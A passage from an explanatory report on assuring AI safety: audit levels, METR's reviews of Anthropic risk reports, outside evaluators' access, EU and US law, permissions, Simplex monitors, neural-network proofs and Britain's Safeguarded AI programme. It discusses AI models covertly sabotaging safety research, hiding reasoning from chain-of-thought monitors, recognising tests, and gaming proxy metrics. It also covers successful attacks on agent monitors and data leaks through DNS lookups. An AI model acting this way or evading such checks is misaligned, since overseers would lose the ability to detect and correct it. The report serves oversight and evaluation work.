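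| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs throughout the company's infrastructure; full access for several independently chosen teams | Verification of the hardware, destructive tests of sample chips, unannounced inspections, rewards for whistleblowers | Possibly late 2027, with significant investment |

An AAL-1 audit can find dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal and obvious gaps between a company's policies and its documentation. Otherwise, the auditors mostly accept the company's statements without verifying them. They might report that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that a system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. Like a clean test of the customer-records agent, this result depends on the testers' skill and patience.

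At AAL-2, auditors draw their conclusions mainly from evidence they gather themselves. They can discover sloppy safety work or a company's decision to report only its most flattering test results. But they assume that the parts they sample are typical and that the company is not deceiving them, so a company could probably hide a model or a training run. Audits at AAL-1 and AAL-2 are therefore useful mainly for finding honest errors and negligence.

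Audits at AAL-3 and AAL-4 also aim to detect deception. At AAL-3, the auditors track the company's computing power, so a large secret training run would leave some of it unaccounted for. They still assume that their monitoring works and that at least one auditor is honest and competent. At AAL-4, they also look for tampering with the monitoring. Brundage and colleagues think audits this strict might be necessary to verify an AI safety agreement between the United States and China, since neither government would trust the other's claims.

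They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They estimate that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the two highest levels several million dollars a year, though they call these figures very uncertain. These are small sums for a company that spends billions on computing. The shortage of qualified auditors and the companies' reluctance to open their records are probably more serious obstacles.

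### How an accurate audit can mislead

Auditors can be right about everything they examined and still give a false impression of the company. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error. A developer usually has many models, including early versions, research models that only its staff use and special versions for individual customers. If auditors examine only the flagship product, which may well be the best behaved, they can miss a riskier internal model with wider permissions. The isolation failures of 2026 happened during the developers' own testing and training, so even a flawless audit of their public chatbots could have missed them.

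A finding can also go out of date within days or weeks, even if the developer doesn't retrain the model. A new tool, a looser filter or a different rule for deciding which model answers which user can change what the system does. If an auditor passes the customer-records agent on Friday, when it has no e-mail tool, and the vendor adds one on Monday, the report is still accurate for Friday's version but doesn't cover the one the buyer is now using. Brundage and colleagues want every finding to list the conditions under which it holds and to lapse automatically when one of them changes.

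A system made of safe parts can be unsafe. A model that refuses harmful requests in an ordinary chat may still cause harm as part of an agent that carries out a long series of actions with software tools. Strong controls can also make a system fairly safe even when its model is worrying. Testing each part separately will not reveal either effect.

For these reasons Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company, including its computing hardware and how it makes decisions. That would avoid some abstraction errors, but auditors would have so much more to examine that they would have to choose samples. At the lower levels, they would depend on the company to tell them what there is to sample.

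### What METR took on trust in 2025

An early outside review of an AI developer's safety case shows how much can depend on the developer's answers. In 2025 Anthropic argued that its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low risk of sabotage, meaning actions a model takes on its own that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. For example, a model might secretly spoil safety research or tamper with its successors' training data. Its main claims were that Opus 4 was unreliable on long, complex tasks, could not reliably hide its reasoning while doing them, and was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted from one conversation to the next. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examined the argument.

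METR's reviewers read the unredacted report, an internal critique of it and other confidential material. They also needed facts about the model's design and training, which they could not inspect, so they sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions and asked it to confirm each one. One was that nobody had trained the model to conceal an ability. Another was that the model did not do unusually large amounts of computation between the visible pieces of text it produced, where it might reason without anyone noticing.

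Several assumptions concerned the chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers. Developers read this text for signs of bad intentions. But if training penalises a model for writing about cheating, the model may learn to cheat without writing about it, which would make its chain of thought a poor guide to its behaviour.

Anthropic first replied that training had put only negligible pressure of this kind on the chain of thought. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. The correction came from Anthropic's own investigation, since METR had not measured anything that contradicted the first answer. Asking follow-up questions is a good way to find honest mistakes, but a company that wanted to deceive its reviewers could have given the same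 false answer twice.

METR tried to check whether Anthropic's answers were honest by asking to interview employees who had not seen them. Anthropic called for volunteers and let METR contact staff privately. By publication, METR had interviewed only one employee, whose account was not substantially inconsistent with the company's. METR also could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing had gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models. The public can read the checklist but not Anthropic's answers.

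METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low, but found some of Anthropic's reasoning overconfident. It thought Opus 4 could have learned to keep misaligned reasoning out of its chain of thought, and to recognise tests without visibly reasoning about them. In that case, good behaviour in the tests would be weaker evidence than Anthropic claimed. METR was not very worried, partly because Opus 4's abilities were limited, but that reason is weaker for more capable models.

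An earlier draft of the review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues, while the published version lists 3 significant and 9 minor ones. Some of the issues in the published version were new, and Anthropic had addressed many of the earlier ones by changing its report. The review therefore improved the safety case before the public saw it. The issue counts are also public, unlike the results of a Common Criteria laboratory.

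### The 2026 reviews

In May 2026, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion that the catastrophic risk from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development (R&D) was very low. This finding does not imply that the risk was high. METR (2026) published an original and an updated version of the review, and expected Anthropic to revise the public report along the lines anticipated in the updated version.

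METR then reviewed two sections of Anthropic's next report, *Risk Report* (2026), published in August. One section dealt with misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic made eight claims, including that its models were unlikely to be very good at acting covertly and that severe, widespread misalignment was very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. It also listed ways it might be wrong, such as its models recognising tests more often than it believed.

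Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 20 October, as relatively lightweight. They relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it but did neither, and the reviewers say they changed none of their conclusions during Anthropic's publication review. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, sums up METR's position on the risk report as questioning the methodology but affirming that the risk is low.

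For the section on automated R&D, METR had much more information, including extensive non-public data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

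In a companion report on how much AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic, METR estimated that AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. It estimated that AI's contribution to the research probably accounted for most of the increase. The blogger thezvi quotes these figures in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, along with the METR researcher Ajeya Cotra, who thought that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold of "dramatic acceleration".

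A few days later, Anthropic decided that its new model Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the threshold. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi objects that nobody could say this with confidence after METR's estimate. METR's estimate concerned a different internal model, so the findings don't strictly contradict each other, but he considers the two models reasonably close in ability.

Deeper access did not settle this question, partly because the threshold is vague. If a developer promises to act when its research accelerates "dramatically", an auditor can measure the acceleration carefully and still disagree with the company about whether it is dramatic.

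Narrower investigations give more definite results. In March 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities, according to METR's *Updates*. In October METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had successfully done the same at OpenAI. A company can hardly deny that an attack worked, though it may dispute how much the vulnerability matters.

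Preparing for an outside review can also help a developer find what it missed. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 records of model activity for cases in which its models broke into real systems, but it missed some. It noticed the gap in August while assembling records for METR, and found a fourth incident in them, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

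### METR's staff inside Anthropic

On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equivalent to that of its own risk assessment teams. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about risks, incidents and company practices. Anthropic can require narrowly defined redactions, and METR can publicly question them without revealing the redacted content. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch article, says Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with the METR team as they would with colleagues working on alignment.

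Accounts differ on how the terms of METR's access treat customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture. Reuters reports that these remain off limits to METR. An earlier version of the Reuters story, published by CNA as *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, describes them as topics for redaction, as does UA.News. The difference matters most for model architecture, because an auditor who has seen it but may not describe it can still say whether it changes the conclusion, while one who has not seen it must ask the company, as METR did in 2025 about computation between visible pieces of text.

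Anthropic had been less generous earlier that week, when Reuters reported that it and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outside reviewers could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets. The day before the announcement, METR proposed that developers allow reviewers to interview staff privately, publish promptly, and disclose any redactions or limits on their access.

Anthropic is creating three tiers of outside evaluators, and METR is so far the only one in the highest. Middle-tier evaluators get less information but, like METR, can publish without Anthropic's approval, subject to redactions. Lowest-tier evaluators investigate narrow questions and need Anthropic's permission to publish. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, started in the lowest tier by reviewing the August report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons. People discussing "outside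 evaluators" can easily miss the differences between tiers. A favourable review is weaker evidence when the company can block publication, because readers never see the reviews it blocked.

Not all the new terms applied to METR's two reviews of the August report. Jurkovic and colleagues say they were engaged before the announcement and expect different terms in future. According to METR, Anthropic could redact "any non-public information" for the November review, which is much broader than the categories announced in October. METR could still disclose whether Anthropic had used this right and whether the findings depended significantly on redacted material.

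According to uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German translation of METR's text, METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They could publish their overall conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted much of the evidence they had found most informative from the companion report. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers. METR warned that the public would have to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal, so for most readers the report is itself an attestation.

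Anthropic compared the arrangement to the permanent inspectors that regulators place in large banks. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs answers that banks get whole teams of examiners, and that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". Krell works for a security vendor and was commenting on a news story, but his point about capacity is sound, because six people can't read everything that a large company's safety teams write, let alone check it.

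The new arrangement seems to fall between AAL-2 and AAL-3. The access is broad and continuing, but AAL-3 also requires several accredited auditors, authority to examine anything, and an oversight body that receives the unredacted reports. METR can only publish its findings, whereas a bank examiner acts for a regulator that can order the bank to change.

### OpenAI's pledge and three dismissals

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on 12 September 2026 that the company would follow Anthropic in giving outside evaluators more access. About three weeks later, OpenAI dismissed three employees who worked on safety: Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the attack on Hugging Face, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

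The three say OpenAI used a pretext to punish them for speaking openly about safety or working with outside researchers. Balesni wrote that in his exit call OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". He denied sharing the company's intellectual property. He feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to end its relationship with METR. In an open letter, the three urged OpenAI to keep working with outside researchers and warned that their former colleagues would be afraid to speak.

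OpenAI says the three researchers broke clear rules on handling sensitive information. Its first statement said they had mishandled such information "outside established company procedures", according to the Wall Street Journal, as quoted in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* by the blogger thezvi. On 9 October OpenAI added that its investigation had found "a significant breach of trust" beyond what the letter described. It denied dismissing anyone for raising concerns and said it agreed with the letter's recommendations. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* gives that statement in full.

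An outsider can't tell from this who is right. OpenAI has not published its evidence and says it does not want a public exchange, while the former employees have an interest in being believed. METR's report of 22 October on OpenAI's monitoring systems suggests that its relationship with OpenAI survived, although METR may have finished the work before the dismissals.

The dismissals could make audits harder, whatever the reason for them. An auditor at AAL-2 or above needs employees to say what really happens, including when it differs from the written policy. Employees who think talking to an outside evaluator could get them fired will say less or won't volunteer. Balesni, Korbak and Wang may have broken a sensible rule. If they did, OpenAI needs to make clear to the remaining staff what they may tell an auditor.

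In its October statement, OpenAI said it was still finalising contracts with outside assessors and would announce details in the coming weeks. Anthropic's terms were about to become public at that point. As with Anthropic's arrangement, the value of OpenAI's to outsiders will depend on its terms, above all whether the assessors can publish without permission.

### Who pays and who chooses

Brundage and colleagues would bar auditors from taking money from the companies they audit at AAL-3 and above. At AAL-2 they ask only for weaker protections, such as income from several clients and a waiting period before anyone moves between an auditor and a developer. The Gujarat experiment tested its new rules only as a package, so changing how auditors are paid might achieve little on its own.

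Donations are one alternative to fees. METR says it raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. If an AAL-3 audit cost $5 million a year, all of this money would pay for about 14 years of auditing one developer, but it also has to cover METR's research. Few other evaluators are likely to raise as much. Commercial evaluators, such as Accenture's AI business Faculty, need paying clients. Anthropic is also arranging to work with Faculty.

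An evaluator can depend on a developer without taking its money. Anthropic and OpenAI choose who reviews them, and experts told Reuters that this raises doubts about independence. METR's staff can do their work at Anthropic only while it gives them access, so they have some reason to stay on good terms with it. METR's published disagreements in May and November suggest that this has not silenced it. But the public can't see whether an evaluator chose a gentler question or dropped a difficult one.

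Assigning auditors at random, as in Gujarat, would require more qualified evaluators than there are. Brundage and colleagues instead recommend an independent "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Their model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises the firms that audit American public companies. They also suggest that auditors count a refusal of access without good reason against the company, as financial auditors already do. This rule would need almost no extra resources, and it makes hiding information less attractive even when the auditor can't find out what was hidden.

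### Self-assessment and outside assessment under EU law

The EU's AI Act (2024) requires "high-risk" AI systems to pass a conformity assessment before they go on the market. These include systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a place at a university. The vendor of the customer-records agent would probably not need an assessment, because answering questions about bills is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses.

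For most uses on the list, the provider assesses itself. It checks its quality management and technical documentation against the Act's requirements, signs an EU declaration of conformity and puts the CE mark on the system. The declaration is a self-attestation to the authorities, who can ask for the supporting documents. A buyer who sees the CE mark may well assume that someone else has tested the system.

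The main exceptions are biometric systems, such as those that identify people by their faces, and AI in products that already need outside approval, such as many medical devices. In these cases, an independent organisation called a notified body assesses the system and issues a certificate. The provider of a biometric system can still assess the system itself if it fully applies official European standards that cover the requirements. The provider selects and pays the notified body, as vendors do under Common Criteria, but a government authority must first approve the body and can withdraw its approval.

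A provider that breaks its duties under the Act risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The limit is €7.5 million or 1% for giving false, incomplete or misleading information to a notified body or an authority. For small companies, each limit is the lower of the two amounts. Tying fines to turnover partly solves the problem of fines too small for a rich company to notice. A provider that lies to hide a fault could face both fines.

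The EU has postponed these duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, through an amendment that took effect in July 2026 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). It did so partly because the European standards were not ready. Without them, providers would have had to declare that they met broad requirements such as "appropriate" accuracy, with little agreement on what that means.

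### Audits and false statements under state law

Illinois's SB 315 requires annual audits of developers from 2028, whereas the EU's assessments cover a particular system and its intended use. An annual audit suits the parts of a company that change slowly, such as its safety culture and its procedures for handling incidents. Brundage and colleagues recommend reviewing these once or twice a year, but they also want additional reviews whenever a developer trains or releases a major model, and automatic monitoring in between. A developer that releases a model every two months would release about six between annual audits.

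The standard auditors use matters just as much. If they compare a developer's conduct with its own safety framework, which seems natural where state law already requires one, a developer with a vague framework will pass easily. Even an honest auditor could then confirm that the company did everything it promised, though it may have promised little.

California's SB 53 (2025) relies on developers' own statements. Large frontier developers must publish a safety framework and may not make materially false or misleading statements about how they follow it. A statement made in good faith that was reasonable under the circumstances is not a violation. This protects honest mistakes, but because the statement must also be reasonable, a developer can't safely avoid checking whether it is true. A more serious weakness is that the attorney general can seek a fine of at most $1 million per violation,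 which would not deter a false claim that brings in $10 million, even if detection were certain.

California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, proposed that the attorney general approve private organisations to certify AI models and applications. Each organisation would set its own safety requirements in a plan that the attorney general had accepted, and could withdraw a certificate. The attorney general could withdraw the organisation's approval. If a product injured someone or damaged property while it was certified, its developer would have had a defence in court.

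That defence would give developers a strong reason to seek certification, even if the law did not require it. It would also make lenient certifiers attractive, because their certificates would offer the same protection as those from strict ones. TRUSTe's privacy seal attracted dubious websites even though it gave them no legal advantage. Whether SB 813's certificates would do better depends almost entirely on how willing the attorney general is to shut down a lenient certifier, perhaps years before anyone can show that a certified product was dangerous.

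AB 1405, also from 2025, proposed a public register of AI auditors and a way for people to report an auditor's misconduct to the state. The bill would let buyers identify an auditor and give the auditor's employees somewhere to report a false audit, but it would not provide attestation about any AI system. Gujarat's auditors also needed official certification, so a register alone may change little.

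### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with President Trump on the control of advanced AI. The companies agreed to have internal controls, an external auditor and a responsible board committee, and Trump said he would appoint someone to oversee the accord, the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (September 2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it, according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (September 2026).

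The accord could still make outside auditing normal at companies that had not planned it, such as Meta and xAI. But as with most voluntary commitments, a company can claim to have kept its word after appointing a friendly auditor with a narrow task, and it can drop the auditor without breaking any law.

If a company told customers that an independent auditor had approved its safeguards when no audit had taken place, the Federal Trade Commission could treat the claim as deception, as it did when TRUSTe skipped its promised annual checks. States could also sue under their own consumer laws, as several have done over OpenAI's safety claims. But if a developer says only that it "works with external auditors", in line with the accord, a court would have very little to test.

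## Building limits into AI systems and letting outsiders check them

Even with audits and laws, the public has to rely on somebody's report. A limit outside the model requires less trust from people who can inspect it, and companies can already build several kinds. Proofs about AI models cover far less, and the most ambitious proposal, a mathematical guarantee covering everything a powerful system does, is still being researched. People who can't visit the data centre also need a way to confirm that a limit or proof applies to the system they are using.

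### Permissions, networks and budgets

An agent told not to open other customers' records may still open them, either because the model fails to follow the instruction or because an attacker overrides it. A permission is stronger because the database enforces it. When a clerk starts on a complaint, the company with the customer-records agent could issue a digital key that opens only that customer's record, then cancel the key when the clerk finishes. If an attacker used a hidden instruction to take over the agent while the key was active, they could reach one customer's record instead of all 200,000.

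An agent that handles complaints and can see only one customer's record at a time could still misuse that access, for example by changing the customer's address to an attacker's. If it keeps notes, it could also carry data from one complaint to the next. The restriction also makes the agent less useful to the company, because it can't notice that forty customers have the same billing error.

Cutting the network link blocks every outside address, but companies often leave small openings. Most programs use the Domain Name System, the internet's directory, to find the machine behind a name. A request to look up "4471.example.com" delivers the number 4471 to whoever runs the directory server for example.com. An agent that can only look up names can still send data out this way, a few characters at a time. Organisations with very sensitive data sometimes use a data diode, an optical link with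 a light source at only one end. Data can't travel backwards through it even if attackers control the computers on both sides, but the receiving side also can't request that a lost message be resent.

A spending cap limits the size of a loss but not its likelihood. With a cap of $500 a day, an agent that goes wrong unnoticed for 30 days can lose $15,000, and a thousand such agents can lose $15 million. The payment service also has to track spending correctly. If it checks the balance before each payment but updates it only after the payment, ten payments of $500 sent at the same moment may all go through. The cap covers only money that passes through the capped account, so an agent that can sign a two-year contract may commit the company to far more.

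Limits in software are only as reliable as the program that enforces them. That program is often the operating system's kernel, which controls what other programs can access. seL4 is a small kernel with a machine-checked proof that its code meets its specification. HACMS, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA, used components with such proofs in real vehicles, including a manned helicopter. *Safeguarded AI* (Ammann, 2026) reports that the components withstood sustained attacks by hired experts.

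Klein and colleagues (2009), in *seL4*, report that the proof took about 20 person-years for some 8,700 lines of code. At the same rate, a program of 100,000 lines would take about 230 person-years. It would probably take more, since Ammann notes that the effort has historically scaled poorly with system size.

### A simple controller in reserve

Lui Sha described a design called Simplex in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). A complex controller that nobody can fully verify does the normal work. A monitor switches to a simple, verified controller while that controller can still keep the system safe. One of Sha's examples is the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated flight controller and a second one based on the older 747's.

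Suppose an AI model steers a warehouse vehicle and a monitor can apply the brakes. The motor can't drive the vehicle faster than 2 metres per second, and the brakes reduce its speed by 1 metre per second every second, so stopping takes at most 2 metres (the speed squared, divided by twice the deceleration). The monitor measures the distance to the nearest obstacle ten times a second, and the vehicle can travel up to 0.2 metres between measurements. The monitor therefore applies the brakes whenever an obstacle is within 2.2 metres, and the vehicle stops in time whatever the model does.

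An engineer can check this argument and its assumptions on one sheet of paper. It assumes that the sensor detects the obstacle, the obstacle stands still, and the brakes work immediately. If a wet floor halved the braking force, the vehicle would hit a shelf at about 70% of its top speed. As in the two-channel result, the safety claim depends on the simple part, so the monitor should not share a sensor with the model.

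The limit can also prevent useful work, because a vehicle that always brakes 2.2 metres from a shelf can't pick anything up. A monitor that accounts for the current speed can let a slow vehicle come much closer, but it is more complicated and harder to verify.

Some systems have no obvious safe state. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, point out that switching off a self-driving car's controller on the road would be dangerous, so the backup has to bring the car to a safe stop. An office agent can usually stop and ask a person for help. But if it stops halfway through a refund, the accounts may no longer agree, so its designers have to decide in advance at which points it may be interrupted.

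Harmful behaviour by a language model is usually hard to recognise, so developers often use another model as a monitor. The monitor reads each action the agent proposes and scores how suspicious it looks. The system blocks actions that score above a threshold or sends them to a person. A low threshold catches more harmful actions but also holds up more harmless ones. With 10,000 actions a day and a false-alarm rate of 1%, staff would have to review about 100 harmless actions a day, which takes more than eight hours at five minutes each. The monitor can also miss harmful actions, as METR's successful attacks on such systems at Anthropic and OpenAI showed.

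### Proofs about small neural networks

Engineers can prove some properties of a neural network directly if it is small. The best-known case is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. From the position and speed of another aircraft, it advises a weak or strong turn to the left or right, or reports "clear of conflict". An early version looked up its advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which is a lot for an aircraft's computer. Engineers trained 45 small networks to imitate the table, and together they take up less than 3 megabytes.

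Each network has 300 artificial neurons, which pass on their input if it is positive and output zero if it is not. If we knew which neurons were passing on their input, the network would reduce to linear equations, which computers solve easily. But there are 2^300 possible combinations of active and inactive neurons, far too many to try.

In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) presented a program that can rule out most combinations without trying them. They described a dangerous situation, such as an aircraft straight ahead and approaching, and had the program search for an input fitting that description that makes the network report "clear of conflict". If the program establishes that no such input exists, the network never makes this mistake within the range of inputs described, which no number of passed tests could show.

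They proved this property for 42 of the networks. The program disproved another property for one network by finding an input that made it switch to a different turn when it should have kept advising "weak left" or reported no conflict. Some of the searches took more than a day.

The proofs cover only the numbers the network receives, so if the radar misses the other aircraft, the network may give the wrong advice even though the proof is correct. The proofs also treat arithmetic as exact, but computers round their results. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2021) used rounding errors to find inputs that fooled image classifiers that a verifier had certified as robust. As with the proved compiler and distributed systems, the problem was a mismatch between the mathematical description and the real machine.

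Later tools can check much larger networks, but only for much narrower claims. A 2022 competition for such tools included VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million parameters. The tools checked claims such as that slight changes to a particular photograph can't change its label. A network could satisfy that claim and still label the photograph wrongly. The tools can't check that a network recognizes pedestrians correctly in every possible photograph, because nobody can write down exactly which photographs show one.

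Language models are larger still, and people want much broader claims about them. *Toward High-Assurance AI* surveys formal specifications, verifiable computation and related methods, and concludes that none is ready for production use at the scale of the most advanced systems.

### Why nobody can yet prove that a model is honest

Proving that a model never deceives anyone would require an exact specification of deception, which nobody has, so a faster proof program would not be enough. The specification "never states anything false" would require a complete list of truths. "Never states anything it believes to be false" avoids the list but requires a way to read a model's beliefs from its weights, which Dalrymple and colleagues say is difficult for models whose inner workings people don't understand.

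Even that would not exclude true but misleading statements. A used-car seller can say that a car has had only one owner without adding that the owner ran it as a taxi. To rule this out, the specification would have to describe what the listener will conclude, which depends on the listener.

"Harm" is also hard to define, since people disagree about borderline cases and the effects of advice depend on many facts about the world. Engineers can replace a vague term with something measurable, such as the number of customer complaints. But a capable system trying to reduce complaints may do so by making it harder to complain. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

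### Guaranteed safe AI

ACAS Xu's proofs connect a network's inputs to its outputs, but people mostly care about the effects of those outputs. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore propose "guaranteed safe AI", a family of designs that combine an AI system with a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The world model is a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect its surroundings. The specification states which effects are acceptable. The verifier uses the world model to check that the system, or each action it proposes, meets the specification.

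Suppose an AI model controls the pumps of a storm-water tank and proposes to leave them off while electricity is expensive. The tank holds 1,000 cubic metres and contains 600. According to the world model, rain adds between 0 and 150 cubic metres an hour. The specification is that the tank must not overflow. If the pumps stay off for two hours, the tank will contain at most 900 cubic metres, so the verifier approves the proposal. If they stay off for three hours, the total could reach 1,050, so the verifier rejects it. Neither check requires knowing how the AI model arrived at its proposal.

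Nobody can assign probabilities to the values in the range of 0 to 150, so the plan has to be safe for all of them. Where probabilities are available, the verifier can instead calculate an upper limit on the chance of an overflow, and the specification has to state what chance is acceptable. Dalrymple and colleagues would ideally leave that decision to collective deliberation and not to the developer alone.

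One scale ranks verifiers from 0 to 10. Improvised testing is at level 1, and strong guarantees begin at level 8, where engineers know how much they have left unchecked when they stop. At level 10, the proof is short enough for people to read. Longer proofs can be trustworthy too, because checking a proof is much easier than finding one and takes only a few hundred lines of human-written code. An untrusted AI system could therefore search for the proof.

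The proposal also includes more modest projects that don't require a general definition of harm, such as a DNA synthesiser that provably can't produce certain pathogens, and AI chips that stop working outside a permitted area or after a set time.

### Objections and replies

A valid proof does not guarantee safety if the world model is wrong. For example, a storm that adds 250 cubic metres an hour would overflow the tank within two hours, even though the proof was valid. Dalrymple and colleagues say the model should include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan of n steps that meets the specification in the model will meet it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. With an error probability of one in 10,000 per step, this lower bound is about 99% for 100 steps and 90% for 1,000.

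Someone still has to estimate ε, and estimating very small values is subject to the same limits as any other test. A monitor can help by comparing the model's predictions with what happens. In the example, it would switch on the pumps as soon as the rain exceeded 150 cubic metres an hour.

Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if AI systems become able to carry out complicated plans reliably enough to endanger humanity, then sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. Even if so, people might not be able to read and check such a model. They acknowledge that a model of human behaviour may not be both understandable and accurate. They propose letting the simulated people do anything within a broad range and requiring the AI's plan to be safe in every case. This works for pumps, because their operators can take only a limited range of actions. For a chatbot it would probably block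 nearly everything, because a determined person can misuse almost any useful answer.

Their last reply is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit, so a regulator can challenge them. This is an advantage over a developer's general assurance that the risk is low, but the assumptions may still be false. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes such models as still challenging to construct.

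Dalrymple and colleagues respond to the objection that harm is hard to define by arguing that most other approaches also need a formal statement of what an AI system should aim for. They add that AI can help by suggesting specifications and finding cases where two of them conflict. The comparison with other approaches is only partly fair, because a developer can train a model on examples of good and bad advice without defining harm. Such training provides no guarantee, but it is already possible, while a guarantee about harm in general requires a definition first.

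Proofs may also take too much work. Dalrymple and colleagues expect AI to do most of it, perhaps a system that interacts only with a proof checker and is limited to mathematics and computer science. Engineers could also make each proof easier by verifying a system's behavior for only a limited period, after which it would shut down or enter a safe mode unless they approved it again. Once specifications and tools exist, verifying another system should take much less work, whereas a thorough set of tests has to be run again for each new model. These reductions in work are plausible, but nobody has yet measured them for a general-purpose AI system.

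Another way around the difficulty is to extract what a network has learned and turn it into ordinary code, which is easier to verify. According to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, this would also limit what the system can do. Some learned abilities are hard to write as code, however. A physicist can usually program a method she has discovered for steering a rocket, but not the way she recognises her mother.

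### Britain's Safeguarded AI programme

The largest practical test of these ideas described in the sources, a programme called Safeguarded AI, has changed direction. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funding agency, backed it with £59 million, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page. The original plan, from 2024, was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in areas such as energy under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a verified "gatekeeper".

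In November 2025 ARIA cancelled a competition to choose a team that would train AI models for this purpose. David Dalrymple, who then directed the programme, said in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that he would probably have selected none of the applicants. AI models had improved faster than he expected, so he thought many of the necessary abilities would soon be available anyway. ARIA moved the £18 million it had set aside to software tools for writing and checking proofs.

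ARIA then dropped a planned round of projects on physical systems. It said rapid progress had disproved its hypothesis that "high-risk dual-use AI might not be made openly available". A gatekeeper offers little protection if people can get equally dangerous models without one. Nora Ammann, who took over as director, writes in the revised plan of May 2026 that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely.

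The programme now concentrates on proving that software written by AI is secure. Dalrymple's favoured demonstration was a firewall, with a proof of its security, to protect the internet connections of power grids and water systems. ARIA invited some teams to build verified components and others to attack them. The programme is due to end in late 2027, but it was still accepting proposals in autumn 2026 and promised applicants an answer by 30 November, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* call for applications.

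The new aim is narrower, since a proof about a firewall doesn't make the AI system that wrote it safe. But it is better supported by experience with compilers and kernels that have been proved correct, and the firewall would protect a water system from hostile AI agents no matter who built them. Ammann expects people to spend their time checking specifications and assumptions while AI agents produce the proofs. She also notes that outsiders need good reason to believe that a proof is about the system they are checking and not a different one.

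### Reproducible builds

A buyer who has read a program's source code still doesn't know whether the vendor's finished program came from it. The SolarWinds attackers exploited this gap. A reproducible build lets anyone with access to the source code check that the finished program matches it.

The vendor publishes the source code and the exact version of every tool used to turn it into a finished program. Engineers remove anything that would make two builds differ, such as the time of day, the name of a folder or the order in which a computer processes the files. Anyone can then repeat the build and should get an identical file. People compare the files by calculating a hash of each one, a short fingerprint that changes if even one bit of the file changes. If an attacker has tampered with the vendor's build server, the vendor's hash will not match the others.

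Matching hashes don't show that the source code is safe, and everyone may have used the same faulty compiler. Preparing a large program for reproducible builds can also take a lot of work, because every outside library has to build reproducibly too.

Outsiders can check that two people have the same AI model by comparing hashes of the weights, but for most models they cannot confirm that the developer trained the model as described. They would have to repeat the training, which costs far more than compiling a program and may not produce identical weights.

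### Remote attestation and Apple's Private Cloud Compute

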